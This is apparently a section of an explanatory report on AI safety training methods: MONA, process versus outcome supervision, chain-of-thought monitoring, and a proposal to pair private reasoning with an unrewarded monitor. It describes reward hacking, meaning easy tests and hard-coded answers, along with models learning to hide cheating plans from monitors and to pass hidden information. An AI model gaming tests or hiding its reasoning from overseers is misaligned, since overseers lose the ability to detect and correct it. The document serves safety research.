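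The group thought a developer could reasonably accept a slight loss of monitorability if process supervision greatly improved a model's alignment. Process supervision might make models reason more safely, and might help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. The group also considered whether companies should show the reasoning to users, who could report problems. They made no recommendation, because public embarrassment might push companies to train the reasoning to look safe.

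A one-step horizon removes some of the motive for hiding. In the test-writing example, an overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and easy tests 0.6, and the later program earns 0.7 or 1.0. Suppose the overseer also reads the reasoning at step one and deducts 0.3 if the model writes that it is choosing easy tests so that its program will pass:

| Step one | Reward with a one-step horizon | Reward when step two also counts |
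|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Easy tests, with the plan written down | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Easy tests, with no mention of the plan | 0.6 | 1.6 |

With the full horizon, the deduction teaches the model to hide the plan, because hiding it changes the plan from the lowest-scoring option to the highest-scoring one. With a one-step horizon, thorough tests score highest whether or not the model hides the plan, so hiding it gains nothing. In MONA's loan experiment, a model similarly learned to pass on hidden information only when training rewarded it for the later decision.

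A short horizon doesn't help with single-step exploits, such as hard-coding the expected answers in a program. The earlier table still applies to these, and penalising the reasoning favours cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. If a step's reasoning merely reveals something the overseer dislikes, training also still favours leaving it out, because the omission immediately raises the score.

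### Private reasoning, public steps

MONA doesn't require the overseer to score the reasoning, so a developer could combine it with monitoring an unrewarded chain of thought. In an online discussion of process-based training, one commenter proposed letting the model use a private chain of thought at every step to think freely about how to win approval. The model then presents its chosen step to an overseer, who scores only that step. The short horizon removes the reward for setting up a later exploit. A monitor reads the private reasoning for attempts to cheat within the step, and its output is never used to calculate the reward.

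MONA and the monitor cover each other's weaknesses quite well. The monitor can catch single-step exploits that MONA does not prevent, if the model mentions them in its chain of thought. Unlike a penalty on the reasoning, monitoring gives the model no direct incentive to stop mentioning them.

The commenter compared this to an older idea called "Shoggoth and Face", repeated at each step. One model does the reasoning and a second turns it into text that people see and judge. Separate models would also address the indirect pressure from shared weights, because training the second to look good would no longer change the first model's weights. A developer would have to train and run two models, and the first would still need some reward for being useful.

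Hiding the reasoning makes the overseer's job harder. In Christiano's bridge example, Hugh can't give a sensible rating unless he knows which possibilities Arthur is considering. The model could explain itself in the step it presents, but training would then reward persuasive explanations. A monitor could compare each explanation with the private reasoning, as long as the comparison doesn't affect the score either.

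The developer also needs to decide what to do when the monitor finds cheating. Discarding the flagged runs and training on the rest selects for runs in which the model cheated without saying so. Repairing the environment is safer, though it still causes the slow selection described earlier. No published experiment appears to have tested the combination on a capable agent.

### Why process-based training fell out of favour

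The paper by Korbak's group prompted an exchange in July 2025 about how opinion had changed. One commenter recalled that, a couple of years earlier, AI safety researchers had agreed that process-based training should take priority over outcome-based training. As evidence, the commenter cited Anthropic's statement of its views and the DeepMind and OpenAI studies of process supervision. Outcome-based training had since proved far more successful, and had not so far produced the opaque reasoning its critics feared. It had produced plenty of reward hacking, but the chain of thought made this fairly easy to see.

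In the commenter's view, developers had abandoned one safety preference once it became expensive and the danger didn't seem immediate, and they might abandon the rule against training on the chain of thought just as quickly if that made models substantially better. The commenter also warned that the reasoning might no longer be readable in a few years, and that commitments should allow for such changes.

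Rohin Shah denied that there had been a consensus. He remembered many people at OpenAI wanting to avoid process-based training for safety reasons, because it would put pressure on the chain of thought, and he had argued with Daniel Kokotajlo about this. He thought that perhaps five to ten of the thousands of people at Google DeepMind had favoured process-based training on safety grounds. He didn't know what had happened at Anthropic, but would have been surprised if the idea had been central there.

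Another participant remembered this as Shah did. Some safety researchers had tried to defend the limit, but most had not, and agreement on it had never been as broad as the new agreement on preserving the chain of thought. This participant thought such limits were worth defending even if companies later crossed them. The published statements show that three leading developers saw safety advantages in process feedback, but not that any of them had decided to do without outcome rewards.

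Shah still favoured process-based training and described MONA as the most direct experimental test of the safety idea behind it. He saw the two kinds of training as ends of a spectrum, and said he would never have opposed outcome rewards for short tasks whose results can be checked reliably. He cared much more about the choice for long tasks with no clear measure of success. He saw signs that developers would use outcome training for those tasks too, but did not consider the question settled, since reasoning models had existed for only about a year.

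The participant who agreed with Shah's account thought the two kinds of feedback were worth exploring separately but would be bad to mix. The first table in this section shows the danger. Leaving cheating out of the reasoning increases the model's reward only when the test rewards cheating and the reasoning is also penalized. Mixing often worked well in the mathematics experiments, where the answer keys were hard to cheat and there was less cheating to hide. The objection is strongest for agents that can tamper with their tests and whose overseers read their reasoning.

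The same participant doubted that purely process-based training could compete with outcome training. In the discussion that produced the private-reasoning proposal, one side argued that process-based training only teaches a model to imitate its teacher. The other side replied that judging work is easier than producing it, so the model can surpass its teacher. A creative writer might also learn more from a reaction to each idea than from one mark for the finished story.

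According to their public accounts, developers have so far followed the rule against deliberately training on the chain of thought more closely than the pessimistic commenter expected. OpenAI and Google both state it as policy, and the incidents they have disclosed were accidents. Shah and Farquhar describe a tentative consensus across the industry by July 2026. That consensus has not yet been tested by a case in which training on the reasoning would make a model much more capable.

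### Exploits that need no plan

A monitor is most useful against exploits that the model has to work out. Many multi-step exploits seem to require this, since the model has to prepare something now for a later benefit. But training can also reinforce an exploit that the model first did by chance, such as writing easy tests in MONA's coding experiment. The model can then learn the exploit without ever planning it or having a thought about it that a monitor could read.

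The coding model that leaves out error-checking is another example. After enough training, it may simply write shorter programs, and its reasoning may discuss the algorithm without mentioning the missing checks. The reasoning would not be deceptive, and the monitor would find nothing wrong. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that there will be more of them as models become able to do more without writing their reasoning down.

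New designs could also remove the text altogether. Researchers are developing latent reasoning, in which a model reasons in lists of numbers inside the network instead of writing out tokens. Shah and Farquhar's team has proposed a measure of how much consecutive reasoning a design allows without readable text, and has applied it to a model that doesn't generate text in the usual way. Scaling up outcome training may make reasoning less readable even in ordinary models, because it rewards effective reasoning whether or not it is clear.

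MONA doesn't depend on readable reasoning, and it protects against multi-step exploits whether the model plans them or has learned them as habits. But Shah and Farquhar present AI control, not MONA, as their fallback if the chain of thought stops being a useful guide. AI control includes monitoring what agents do and limiting the harm they can cause.
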